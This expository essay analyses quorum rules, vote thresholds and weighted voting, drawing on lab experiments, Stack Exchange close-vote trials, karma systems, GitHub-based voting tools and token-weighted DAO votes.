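In an experiment, researchers know what each person wants, so they can count the opponents who stay away. For the 2013 paper, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg put 144 students at Heidelberg University into groups of nine for 48 rounds each. Each round, every student was randomly assigned to support either change or the status quo, and named the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer then drew a random cost, and the student voted if it was no higher than their offer. Everyone on the winning side earned 600 points, whether or not they had voted. Some groups had a turnout quorum of four and others an approval quorum of three yes votes, and all groups also played rounds without a quorum.

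Participation averaged 54% without a quorum, 47% with the approval quorum and 40% with the turnout quorum. The researchers counted an offer of zero as a boycott. They estimated that 59% to 84% of opponents of change would boycott the vote under the turnout quorum, depending on how many allies they expected to have, compared with 1% to 25% without a quorum. Even when opponents expected to be in a clear majority and would probably have won by voting, the turnout quorum raised their boycott rate from 2% to 59%. The approval quorum raised the boycott rate by only 17 to 23 percentage points.

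The second experiment, in *What are the best quorum rules?*, gave 216 students 25 points each for voting, to represent people who vote out of duty. The turnout quorum still kept opponents at home, but the approval quorum no longer led to significantly more boycotts. The experiment also tested a rejection quorum, under which four no votes blocked the change. The paper uses the students' offers to calculate how often the status quo would win for each division of opinion in a group of nine.

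| Status quo supporters v. supporters of change | No quorum | Turnout quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v. 3 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 v. 4 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 v. 5 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 v. 6 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The turnout quorum made the smaller group more likely to win in all four cases, reducing the status quo's chances when most people supported it and increasing them when most people wanted change. The approval quorum added about 4 points to the status quo's chances in every case, and the rejection quorum added between 7 and 18 points. An organisation that wants to protect the status quo can use either of these two, since it knows in advance which side they help.

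Yoichi Hizen's *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums* (2012) reports an experiment in which 78 students at Hokkaido University voted in groups of 13, with quorums ranging from 1 to 13 people. Voting was free, and the students knew which side was likely to be larger. Each student earned 200 yen if their side won, nothing if it lost and 100 yen if the vote was void. The vote was void in 41 of the 48 rounds with a quorum of nine or more, but in only 2 of the 72 rounds with a smaller quorum.

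The students on the side likely to be smaller caused most of this by staying away. When each student had a 60% chance of joining the larger side, turnout on the smaller side fell from 70–90% to 10–30% once the quorum reached seven. The larger side mostly kept voting. In the published version, Hizen (2021) also reports that boycotts were more common in larger groups, and recommends either no quorum or one that most voters expect turnout to exceed easily.

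These groups were small enough for one ballot to matter, which is rarely true of a national referendum. Hizen points out that a boycott among millions of voters needs strong leadership or a reliable idea of what others will do. In Italy, the Church and politicians have provided that leadership.

Vorobyev and colleagues disagree with the view that approval quorums are much better than turnout quorums. In their model, where voting has a cost, approval and turnout quorums of the same size often produce the same result. If opponents expect the proposal to fall short of the quorum, they stay at home under either rule, so it needs the same number of yes votes under both. The experiments compared an approval quorum of three with a turnout quorum of four, so the different quorum sizes may explain part of the difference between the rules. Overall, the model still supports either an approval quorum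 of close to half the electorate or no quorum at all.

### Online votes without an electorate

A percentage quorum only works if someone knows how many people are entitled to vote. On OpenChaos, a turnout quorum of 1% of GitHub accounts would have required about 2,000 times as many votes as the first winning proposal received. In a DAO, the number of voting tokens is known, but it's hard to tell how many of their owners are still paying attention.

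If a site requires a minimum number of votes instead of a percentage turnout, a smaller version of the paradox remains. Under the sample GitConsensus settings (at least 5 votes and 65% approval), a proposal with 4 votes for and none against fails. If one opponent votes against it, it passes with 5 votes and 80% approval.

A public running count makes a quorum easier to exploit. In a referendum, opponents have to guess whether turnout will reach the quorum. On a site that shows the tally, they can see that a proposal is one vote short of the quorum and hold back. Where the site lets people withdraw votes, opponents can vote no at first and take their votes back just before the deadline. Hiding the tally would make a boycott harder to time.

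Very low turnout makes a boycott easier. Suppose a community has 10,000 members, 5% of them usually vote, and the quorum is 4%, or 400 people. If 300 members support a proposal and 200 oppose it, the opponents can defeat it if 101 of them, about 1% of the community, don't vote. A much higher quorum would block nearly everything, because most members never vote.

With a quorum of 2%, or 200 people, the 300 supporters would meet it alone, so the opponents would gain nothing by staying away. But a proposal with 150 supporters and 100 opponents could still fail if the opponents boycotted the vote. Counting only yes votes towards the 200 would remove the incentive to boycott any proposal, since the one with 150 supporters would then fail however many opponents voted. It would also stop casual no voters from helping a proposal reach its quorum.

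## Approval thresholds and fixed vote counts

Many online systems have no list of voters from which to calculate a quorum, so they use a fixed vote count and act on a proposal once it has a set number of yes votes. This resembles an approval quorum, except that the number doesn't change with the size of the electorate, and some versions ignore votes against. Other systems use an approval threshold, a minimum share of the votes cast that must be in favour. Either rule can include a waiting period, during which a proposal stays open however many votes it has.

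### When the audience outgrows the number

Suppose a site adopts any proposal that gets three yes votes, and each person who sees a certain proposal has a 0.5% chance of voting for it. Among n viewers, the chance of at least three yes votes is

1 − the sum of C(n, k) × 0.005^k × 0.995^(n − k), for k from 0 to 2

Suppose a proposal needs three votes to pass and each viewer independently has a 0.5% chance of voting for it. It has about a 1.4% chance of passing if 100 people see it and an 88% chance if 1,000 do, though the proposal is the same. A proposal that each viewer has a 2% chance of voting for has only a 32% chance of passing if 100 people see it.

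The White House had to raise its fixed signature threshold twice. In September 2011 it opened We the People, a petition website, and promised an official response to any petition that collected 5,000 signatures within 30 days. People could not vote against a petition. Less than two weeks later, with more than 375,000 accounts on the site, the White House raised the threshold to 25,000, according to Pew Research Center (2016). In January 2013 it raised it again, to 100,000. Nextgov's *White House raises We the People response threshold to 100,000 signatures* (2013) reported that 2.4 million new users had joined in the last two months of 2012, and that more than 60% of the petitions that reached the threshold in 2012 did so in those two months. The average time successful petitions took to collect 25,000 signatures had halved from 18 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *White House raises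 petition threshold* (2013).

Audience growth was only one cause. Those months also brought petitions for states to secede after President Obama's re-election and for gun control after the Sandy Hook school shooting, and people probably cared about these more than about the average petition. But the growth was large. The original 5,000 signatures equalled about 1.3% of the accounts the site had after its first days, while 100,000 signatures equalled less than 0.4% of the more than 28 million it had by November 2016. Many of those later accounts were probably dormant, and fewer than half had a verified email address.

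A threshold can grow with the audience if it is a percentage rather than a fixed number of votes. ChaosBot, a program on GitHub that merged changes to its own code by public vote, set its threshold as a percentage of the project's watchers, the users who had asked GitHub for notifications about it. At 2%, for example, a proposal would need 2 votes with 100 watchers and 100 votes with 5,000. This works less well after a burst of publicity, because visitors can vote without becoming watchers. Once interest fades, people who have stopped reading the notifications still count as watchers, so the threshold may be too high for those who remain.

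### Shares of a small vote

An approval threshold does not become easier to meet as the audience grows, but the approval percentage is unreliable when few people have voted. A proposal with 2 votes for and none against has 100% approval, while one with 90 for and 10 against has 90%, though the evidence for the second is much stronger. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommended ranking items by the lower bound of a confidence interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927.

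The method treats the voters as a random sample of everyone who might vote. If the true approval rate is p, the share p̂ among n voters typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Wilson's lower bound is the smallest p for which p̂ lies within z of these typical errors, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives

lower bound = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

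When all n votes are positive, the 95% Wilson lower bound simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so 2 votes out of 2 score 0.34. With 90 positive votes out of 100, the score is 0.83. The formula also corrects a fault in net score, which is positive ratings minus negative ones. In Miller's example, one item has 600 positive and 400 negative ratings, and another has 5,500 and 4,500. The second has the higher net score, 1,000 to 200, although only 55% of its ratings are positive, against 60% for the first. The Wilson lower bound puts the first item ahead, 0.57 to 0.54.

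A site could also apply its approval threshold to the lower bound. The table shows how many yes votes a proposal would need under a plain 65% threshold and under a rule that the lower bound must reach 0.65.

| Votes cast | Plain 65% threshold | Lower bound of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Cannot pass |
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 65 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 680 |

Under this rule no proposal can pass with fewer than eight votes, so the site doesn't need a separate minimum. The rule also gives opponents no reason to stay away, because another no vote always reduces the lower bound.

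The formula's weak point is its assumption that the voters are a random sample. If the 100 voters came from a link that the proposer sent to friends, 90 yes votes are little evidence of what anybody else thinks. The formula is also an approximation, and it is rough for very small votes (an exact calculation gives 0.16 for 2 yes votes out of 2).

Ranking by votes per reader corrects for a proposal's place on the page, and it would also correct for the growing audience. Miller suggests a version that uses page views, because people who look at something without rating it also provide evidence about its quality. A proposal that 0.5% of viewers vote for would score about 0.5% with 1,000 viewers or with 100,000.

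### False acceptance and deadlock

Raising the pass mark makes a site less likely to adopt bad proposals (false acceptance), but more good proposals then fail because they can't collect enough votes (deadlock). Suppose ten people read each proposal, and each votes for a good one with probability 50% and for a bad one with probability 15%.

| Yes votes needed | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
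|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% |
| 7 | 17% | 0.01% |

If approving a bad proposal does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best threshold depends on how many proposals are good. Among 1,000 proposals of which 800 are good, a threshold of three leads to about 80 mistakes and a threshold of five to about 300. If only 200 are good, a threshold of three leads to about 155 mistakes and a threshold of five to about 83.

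More readers can make a vote less likely to reject good proposals or pass bad ones, provided the threshold rises too. With 40 readers and a threshold of 12, about 99.7% of good proposals pass and 1.2% of bad ones do. If the threshold stays at three, nearly every bad proposal passes.

### Three votes or five

Stack Overflow has tried several thresholds for closing questions. Nobody can add an answer to a closed question, but people can still edit it and vote to reopen it. At first, any user with 3,000 reputation points, which the site awards for contributions that other users like, could close a question alone. Stack Overflow's *I Move to Close This Question* (2008) announced that closing a question would take three votes, as would reopening it. A user named Mike Stone had argued that one person could do too much harm, and two users could also take turns closing and reopening the same question.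 The company later raised both thresholds to five.

By 2019 many questions were collecting some close votes but never the fifth. With a threshold of five, 300 votes can close 60 questions; with a threshold of three, they can close 100. In August 2019 the company cut the thresholds for closing and reopening to three for 30 days and compared the results with the periods before and after. Risdal reported in *Experiment results* that questions with one close vote became more likely to be closed and that the reopening system became more effective. Editing of closed questions also improved, and the number of reopened questions rose by a larger proportion than the number of closed ones.

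The number of questions that received at least one close vote stayed about the same, despite fears that an easier rule would set off a wave of them. There were also fears that users would fight over questions. The number of questions that users closed, reopened and closed again rose from 100 to 188, which the company considered small. The company was more worried that the number closed without agreement on the reason rose from 49 to 560, because the author of a closed question needs to know what to fix. Risdal wrote that, before lowering the threshold, the company wanted a rule requiring voters to agree on a reason. The company later made the three-vote threshold permanent.

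The main measure in this trial was bound to improve, because a first vote leads to closure more often when a question needs three votes instead of five, whether or not the question deserves to be closed. The trial did not measure how many of the additional closures were right.

An earlier trial on Software Engineering, another site in the Stack Exchange network, also cut the threshold from five to three, for a month from 9 November 2015. Users and moderators closed 955 of the 1,308 questions posted in that month, or 73%. In the previous eleven months the rate had stayed between 52% and 59%. The share of closed questions that were reopened also rose, from 2.2% to 4.9%, but this offset only a small part of the increase. The staff member who ran the trial decided that the rise in closures made the lower threshold impractical.

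In 2021, Stack Exchange tried letting three votes close a question on 13 of its sites. Total closures fell from 9,715 in the two months examined before the change to 8,754 in the two months examined after it. On Software Engineering, one of the 13, closures fell from 363 to 341, and the share involving moderators, who can close a question alone, fell from 39% to 12%. Three ordinary users could now often close a question before a moderator reached it.

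These trials changed the rule for a whole site at once, so the researchers could only compare one period with another. Such a comparison can be convincing when the jump is large and the earlier record is long and steady, as on Software Engineering in 2015. It is weaker when something else also changes. On the Arduino site, moderators' share of closures rose from 61% to 95% in the 2021 trial, but a new moderator joined midway through the second period. Stack Exchange also picked sites that were struggling with their backlog or relied heavily on moderators, and some would probably have improved anyway. A better trial would randomly assign each new question to the three-vote or five-vote rule, then ask experienced users who didn't know which rule applied whether the question should have been closed.

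On a very small site, even three votes may be too many. *Close vote threshold lowered to three*, a staff post on the Medical Sciences site, reported that 80 users had enough reputation to vote on closing, but fewer than five of them, including moderators, had visited in the past week. Moderators were doing nearly all the closing. The staff lowered the threshold to three but expected moderators to keep doing much of the work.

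### Combining a count, a share and a wait

GitConsensus, the tool that merges GitHub proposals by vote, lets a project combine several rules. The table compares the sample values in its documentation with those one project set in its *gitconsensus.yaml*, the file that holds the rules.

| Setting | Sample | Project | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of votes | 5 | 20 | A few early voters deciding |
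| Yes share, ignoring abstentions | 65% | 80% | Changes that many voters oppose |
| Wait after the latest edit | 24 hours | 120 hours | Changes that nobody had time to read |
| Votes that cancel the wait, if none are against | 10 | 100 | Needless delay |
| Time without edits before a failing proposal closes | 30 days | 30 days | A pile of abandoned proposals |

The project's first two settings allow a change to pass with 16 votes for and 4 against. The Wilson lower bound for that result is 0.58, so 20 votes are too few to show that approval among all likely voters is near 80%.

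Waiting gives people time to read a proposal and prevents a lucky early streak from deciding the result. Suppose a rule requires at least 5 votes and 65% approval, and voters are evenly divided on a proposal. If the tool checks after every vote and merges as soon as the proposal qualifies, the proposal has about a 40% chance of passing by the twelfth vote. If the tool checks only once, after 100 votes, the chance is 0.2%. ChaosBot at one stage closed its votes after two or three hours, which left out anyone who was asleep. A longer vote might have prevented some of the nine breakdowns recorded in its documentation.

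The override for popular changes brings back the fixed vote count and its faults. In the project's file, 100 votes with none against cancel the five-day wait, and the file omits the optional setting for a minimum wait. A project that reaches the front page of a popular site could collect 100 votes within an hour. A single vote against would restore the full wait, so the protection depends on someone voting against the change early.

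A wait that restarts after each edit also lets voters withdraw support if an author changes a proposal they voted for, though many will have left by then. OpenPolitics, a British project that wrote a political manifesto on GitHub, had a stricter rule: a program cleared all the yes votes whenever the text changed (Smith, 2014, *GitHub Democracy*). Voting stayed open for 14 days, and a change needed yes votes from 10% of past contributors. Any contributor could also block a change by giving reasons.

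The block protected people who had contributed only once from being outvoted by the regulars, but Smith reported that some changes had stayed blocked for a long time. Giving every contributor a veto fixes the number of objections needed at one, so changes become more likely to be blocked as a project grows. If each contributor has a 1% chance of blocking a given change, the change has a 90% chance of avoiding a block with 10 contributors, 37% with 100 and 5% with 300. Requiring a small percentage of contributors to block a change would slow this increase, though the regulars could then overrule a lone objector again.

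## Weighting votes by skill or past contribution

The thresholds in the previous section count every ballot equally, whether it comes from a long-time maintainer or a newcomer. If a question has a right answer and some people are better at finding it, giving their ballots more weight can make the result more accurate. A short formula gives the best weights, but it requires knowing how often each voter is right.

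### The best weights for voters of known accuracy

Take a choice between A and B, each equally likely to be the better option, and voters who judge independently, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. One voter, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A. Five others, each right 60% of the time, choose B. If A is better, the chance of exactly these votes is 0.9 × 0.4⁵. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6⁵. Dividing the first by the second gives

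(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)⁵ = 9 ÷ 7.6 = 1.2

so A is slightly more likely to be better, although it lost by five votes to one. If a sixth 60% voter chooses B, the ratio falls to 9 ÷ 11.4 = 0.8, and B becomes the better bet.

Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its option by p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's accuracy. Multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the most accurate rule is a weighted majority vote in which each person's weight is

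w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker voters have a combined weight of 2.03 and six have 2.43, so the strong voter outweighs five of them but not six. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, because a vote from a person who is usually wrong is evidence for the other option.

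Lloyd Shapley proved in 1979 that no rule does better under these assumptions, and Nitzan and Paroush published a proof in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, illustrate the result with a group of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two best members when they agree, and when they disagree, the majority of the other three decides.

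The weights need not be exact. In this group, weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 always give the same result as the logarithms. But a small change in one person's accuracy can change who decides. Among three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third has a weight of 0.85 and the first two have a combined weight of 0.61, so the third should decide alone. If the first person improves to 65%, the first two have a combined weight of 1.02, and simple majority becomes the best rule.

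The same calculation gives the margin a proposal needs to pass. If only 20% of proposals are good, the odds that a proposal is good start at 1 to 4 instead of even, so the yes votes must outweigh the no votes by ln 4 = 1.39, or about four voters who are each right 60% of the time. This assumes that adopting a bad proposal is no worse than rejecting a good one. Shapley and Grofman recommend a special majority whenever one option is more likely to be right or a change is undesirable in itself.

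### Weight and voting power

A voter can have weight but no effect on the result. The simplest case in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) has two voters, both right more than half the time but one more often than the other. The best rule always follows the better voter, so the other's vote never changes the result.

A voter with a small weight can have as much power as voters with much larger ones. For example, if three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2 and a proposal needs a majority of the 100, any two of them can pass it and none can do so alone.

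The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf applied to weighted voting in 1965, measures a voter's power to change the outcome. It starts with a list of every combination of voters whose yes votes would pass a proposal. A voter is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without that voter's yes vote.

| Voting yes | Combined weight | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| A (49) and B (49) | 98 | A and B |
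| A (49) and C (2) | 51 | A and C |
| B (49) and C (2) | 51 | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | None |

The list contains six critical positions, and each voter holds two of them, so each has an index of one third.

Macmillan's *Suggested Readings* notes that Banzhaf used the index to attack the voting system of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York. The county weighted the votes of its six districts in proportion to their populations. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* lists the weights as 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed to pass a proposal. Any two of the three largest districts could reach 58, while one of them together with all three small districts had at most 56, so the small districts could never change a result. One of these was North Hempstead, which had 21 of the 115 votes, or 18%.

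A large electorate can give one heavy voter far more power than their share of the weight suggests. An account with a weight of 100 has about 9% of the total when it votes alongside 1,000 ordinary accounts with a weight of 1 each. If the ordinary accounts vote at random, their margin is smaller than 100 more than 99% of the time, so the heavy account nearly always decides the result. But if they favour one side by 60% to 40%, their margin is about 200 and the heavy account hardly ever matters. The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, so it describes the power a rule makes possible, not how often voters will actually be divided.

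### How projects and websites assign weight

Software projects under the Apache Software Foundation give some votes full weight and others none. Members of a project's management committee cast binding votes, and everyone else may cast advisory ones. A release needs at least three binding yes votes and more yes votes than no votes. A change to the code also needs three yes votes, but a single binding no vote can veto it. Nobody can overrule the veto, but it is valid only if the voter gives a technical reason, such as a security hole.

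Requiring a reason lets others check an objection, which they cannot do with a bare vote. A reviewer who has found a real security hole may be 99.9% likely to be right that the change is bad. That corresponds to a weight of 6.91, enough to outvote 17 people who are each right 60% of the time. Apache also lets people cast fractional votes. A vote of −0.9 means the voter strongly dislikes a change but will not try to block it.

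The Apache DB Project's *Decision Making* rules give binding votes to committers, the contributors with formal standing in the project. A non-committer who wrote most of the code or documentation under discussion may also cast a binding vote on changes to it. The rules treat a vote as a promise to help with the work.

LessWrong, a discussion site, weights votes by karma, a score that rises when others upvote a user's posts and comments. On the scale that jimrandomh and other contributors set out, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding down the button casts a strong vote, which is worth 1 point for a new user, 3 at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000.

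If new users are right 55% of the time, the log-odds formula gives a voter 16 times their weight only if that voter is right about 96% of the time. That is a very large gap in skill for a question like whether a post deserves attention. But voters choose when to cast a strong vote, so its points reflect enthusiasm as well as skill.

The Stack Exchange network generally counts votes equally, but people must earn the right to vote by gaining reputation points, which Stack Exchange describes as a rough measure of how much the community trusts a person. On Stack Overflow, users needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025).

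World driven, a tool that merges GitHub proposals automatically, bases the weight of a review on the reviewer's number of commits, or recorded changes to the code (*How to contribute*). By default, it merges a proposal after ten days. According to its documentation, approving reviews shorten the wait, reviews that request changes lengthen it, and enough requests for changes block the merge. A programmer could gain weight by splitting one change into ten commits. The default settings prevent this by combining the commits in each merged proposal into one, but then correcting a typo earns as much weight as writing a major feature.

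### When the weights go to the wrong people

All these systems use standing as a proxy for accuracy, which nobody can observe directly. If standing is a poor proxy, weighting can be worse than counting everybody equally. In the table, different pairs of the same five voters get triple weight. Two of the five are right 90% of the time, and the other three are right 60% of the time.

| Who has triple weight | How often the group is right |
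|---|---|
| The two 90% voters | 92.7% |
| Nobody | 87.7% |
| One 90% voter and one 60% voter | 87.3% |
| Two 60% voters | 80.1% |

Giving extra weight to the wrong two people lowers accuracy more than giving it to the right two raises it. Suppose a site either picks the right pair or picks two voters who are each right 60% of the time. It has to pick the right pair at least 61% of the time before weighting beats equal votes.

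Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating accuracy from a track record, or having members of the group rate one another. A track record takes many votes to become reliable. After 100 votes with known answers, a voter who is right 60% of the time will typically have a record between 55% and 65%, which correspond to weights of 0.20 and 0.62, a threefold difference. Someone who has been right five times out of five has a measured accuracy of 100%, and so an infinite weight, though one person in 32 would manage this by tossing a coin. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to every record lowers that person's weight to 1.79. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) studies estimated weights more generally, since the original theorem assumes that the true accuracies are known.

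Many open votes never produce a known answer that could be used to measure voters' skill. If voters reject a proposal, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Ratings don't require a known answer. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a group in which judges score experts by how competent they seem, and the judges are independent of one another and of the experts. On a site with karma, however, users score one another, and the scores add weight to their votes.

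Even if each voter's accuracy is known, weights based on it are wrong when votes are not independent. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time but always copy the same friend provide one voter's worth of evidence, so their combined weight should be 0.41, not 1.22. Shapley and Grofman propose treating such a bloc as a single voter. A public tally makes this worse, because a well-known user who votes early can have both the extra weight of a high score and the votes of people who copy them.

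### Reputation earned from votes

When votes determine reputation and reputation determines the weight of votes, a majority can reinforce its own influence. In a debate Henry started about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, which took its voting system from LessWrong, one participant imagined two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. At first, a comment from the larger faction earns about twice as much karma as one from the smaller. If the weight of a vote were proportional to karma, the larger faction's votes would then count double and its comments would earn four times as much, then eight times, then sixteen.

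LessWrong's scale rises much more slowly, which prevents most of this. A strong vote is worth 7 points at 2,500 karma and 8 at 5,000. With those weights, the larger faction's comments earn 67 × 8 = 536 points and the smaller faction's earn 33 × 7 = 231, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 4. The larger faction keeps its advantage, but the advantage does not keep doubling. The participant who gave the example suggested basing weight on how many different people had upvoted a user, minus those who had downvoted them, so that a voter's own weight would not affect anybody else's.

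Strong votes can also let a minority hide a post. Another participant gave the example of nine people casting ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each and three people casting strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. The post ends at 18 − 24 = −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. The majority could respond with strong votes, but they may not realise they are the majority.

Downvotes in such a system also reduce the author's future voting power. One user reported losing voting power after people who disagreed with their controversial stance downvoted their older posts. The forum's rules forbid mass downvoting of one person, but a few votes cast out of dislike are hard to detect. *Revisiting the karma system* adds that karma inflates over time, since stronger votes give recent posts higher scores than similar posts received years ago.

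Defenders of the system replied that they usually agree with negative scores on posts, that unpopular but well-argued posts still do well, and that the users with the most karma disagree with one another. These are impressions from people who stayed on the site, and anyone the karma system drove away was less likely to reply.

### Other topics and newcomers

Voting weight earned in one subject often carries over to another. Suppose a programmer is right 90% of the time about databases and 50% of the time about graphics. The correct weights are 2.20 and 0. A site that records only the average, 70%, would give this person a weight of 0.85 on both subjects, which is too low for databases and too high for graphics.

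On Stack Overflow, reputation earned in any subject counts towards the right to close questions in every subject. The 2018 blog post *Make the Right / Positive Things Easier to Do than Wrong / Negative Things* proposed that people should not vote to close a question unless they have answered at least one with a related tag. It also proposed hiding earlier close votes so that users would judge independently. Codidact, a question-and-answer project, discussed giving people separate privileges for separate kinds of work. As Monica described it, a record of accepted edits would let someone edit without review but not delete posts. Narrower records fit the theory of weighting by skill better, but they leave fewer qualified voters. A site as small as Medical Sciences had so few active close voters that dividing them by subject would have left almost nobody for each one.

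New users have no record, so a reputation rule ignores them even when they know a great deal. The first person to discover that a change breaks a program may well be a newcomer. Stack Overflow moved towards giving newcomers more say in late 2025, when it opened "free votes" to users below the old reputation thresholds. *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) said that the thresholds had once been a practical defence against spam but now worked against openness to new members. Public chat rooms, which used to require 20 points, opened to all registered users in early 2026 (Stack Overflow (2026)). The company also upgraded its anti-spam systems, which took over part of the thresholds' role.

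### Building a record for show

When a record of contributions brings influence, people have a reason to inflate theirs. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on its users' own devices, began in November 2025 and attracted thousands of proposed code changes, including hundreds opened by some contributors' automated systems. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers describe people who copied other contributors' proposals and submitted them as their own. Vincent Koc, chief architect at the foundation behind the project, explained that badges showed how many of a person's changes had been merged, and that maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust. The copiers were trying to increase that number. Maintainers had to work out which of several identical proposals was the original.

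At OpenClaw the merge count influenced maintainers' judgment but gave nobody a formal vote. Under a rule like World driven's, the same trick would give people voting weight directly, which they could use to approve one another's changes. AI coding agents also make the trick easier, because producing a plausible small fix no longer requires much skill or time.

The maintainers began looking for evidence attached to each proposal: transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the coding agent, screenshots, tests and an explanation of the reasoning behind the change. Because this evidence concerns the proposal itself, a stranger can supply it as easily as a regular contributor, but maintainers need more time to check it than to look at a merge count.

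### Votes as advice

Many projects collect votes but leave the decision to someone else. In *Pilot Study of Collective Decision-making in the Code Review Process*, Hirao, Ihara and Matsumoto examined 66,393 code reviews for Qt, a framework for building applications. Reviewers vote for or against a change, and a core reviewer then decides. The study covered only the first round of review, after which a change could be accepted, abandoned or returned to its author for revision.

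Only 59.5% of decisions followed the majority of votes, and nearly all the exceptions were rejections. When most votes were negative, the core reviewer rejected the change 99.9% of the time. When most were positive, the change was accepted only 61.6% of the time. Changes with two votes in favour and one against were rejected 72% of the time, and those with one vote each way 93% of the time.

A negative vote therefore worked almost like an Apache veto, though no rule made it one. This makes sense if reviewers who object have usually found a particular fault, while those who approve have only failed to find one. The order of the votes also mattered. One negative and two positive votes led to a merge 81% of the time when the negative vote came first, but only 4% of the time when it came last. Hirao and colleagues noticed that the first vote often came from an automatic test, which probably explains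 part of this pattern, since the later votes came from people.

The 59.5% figure makes reviewers' votes look less influential than they were. Most of the rejected changes went back for revision, which is often what a reviewer with a small complaint wants. The largest group of exceptions was changes with a single positive vote and no negative one, and fewer than 4% of these were accepted. Without that group, about 84% of the changes with mostly positive votes were accepted. Qt's review system has two levels of approval, and the lower one means the change looks good but somebody else must approve it. The study counted a vote at either level as one positive vote. It also did not record who cast each vote, so it cannot show whether core reviewers listened more to skilled colleagues.

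Advisory votes let a decision-maker weigh people differently without writing the weights down. A core reviewer can trust one person on databases and another on graphics, and can ignore 200 votes prompted by a joke on social media. People also gain less from copying proposals to build a record, because no score automatically gives them influence. But voters can't check how their votes counted, and the reviewer's private favourites may be no better judges than people with high karma scores.

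### The case for some weighting

The mistakes in the five-person group did a lot of harm because even its weaker members were right more often than not, but open votes can attract large crowds who do worse than chance. In the earlier example, 100 informed voters were each right 70% of the time and 1,000 casual voters were each right 48% of the time. Suppose the site can mark 100 accounts as experienced and give them extra weight.

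| Weight of a marked account | All 100 marks go to informed voters | Half the marks go to casual voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Even a marker that is wrong half the time helps a lot, because choosing accounts at random would be wrong 91% of the time. A rough measure, such as a minimum account age or one accepted contribution, might be enough. Either would have reduced the influence of Hacker News visitors on OpenChaos's first merge, although some of them may have been excellent programmers.

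*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) also supports weighting. It finds that when members' skills are only partly known, letting the best member decide is far more likely to be the optimal rule than simple majority is, especially in large groups. But the paper compares how often each rule is exactly optimal, and a rule can be nearly optimal without ever being the best. Shapley and Grofman point out that simple majority may come close to the optimum in large groups. That is plausible when voters are independent and mostly right, but a crowd drawn by a funny title is especially unlikely to meet those conditions.

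The size of the extra weight matters as much as the decision to use it. Several participants in the Effective Altruism Forum debate agreed that votes from new accounts should count for less but wanted a smaller range of vote weights, and one suggested that voting power stop growing at 1,000 karma. A low cap would protect a vote against most crowds of casual visitors and limit what anyone could gain by inflating their record.

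## Weighting votes by stake or strength of preference

Skill is hard to observe, but a site can easily count how many tokens an account holds or how much its owner has paid. If a vote's weight depends on something people can divide among accounts, the weight must be proportional to the amount held, or some people will have a reason to rearrange their holdings before they vote.

### Why weight has to be proportional

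Let f(x) be the weight of an account that holds x tokens. If splitting never pays, somebody with x + y tokens gains nothing by dividing them between two accounts:

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x + y)

If pooling never pays, two people gain nothing by putting their tokens into one account:

f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y)

Both can hold only if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). An account with 3 tokens then has three times the weight of an account with 1, an account with half a token has half the weight, and the same reasoning covers every other fraction. Since no weight is negative, adding tokens never lowers an account's weight, which fixes the values between fractions. So f(x) = c × x for some constant c, and weight is proportional to tokens.

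Any formula that doesn't make votes proportional to tokens rewards splitting tokens across accounts, pooling them in one account, or both. If an account's votes equal the square of its tokens, people with 30 and 40 tokens have 2,500 votes separately (900 + 1,600) and 4,900 if they pool their tokens. If every account has one vote, a person who opens a second account gets a second vote.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a similar result for Bitcoin, which pays people for computing work. Among rules that hand out a fixed reward in full and treat accounts alike, only the proportional rule removes the incentive both to split accounts and to pool them. They also proved that no rule removes both incentives for people who dislike risk, because a pool gives its members a steadier income. Token holders have a different reason to pool, since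 delegating votes to somebody who reads the proposals saves time even though it adds no weight.

Weighting votes in proportion to tokens makes fake accounts useless, since 1,000 tokens carry 1,000 votes whether they are held in one account or a thousand. This is a good reason for DAOs to count tokens instead of people. But anyone can buy tokens, and whoever holds 51% of them wins every majority vote.

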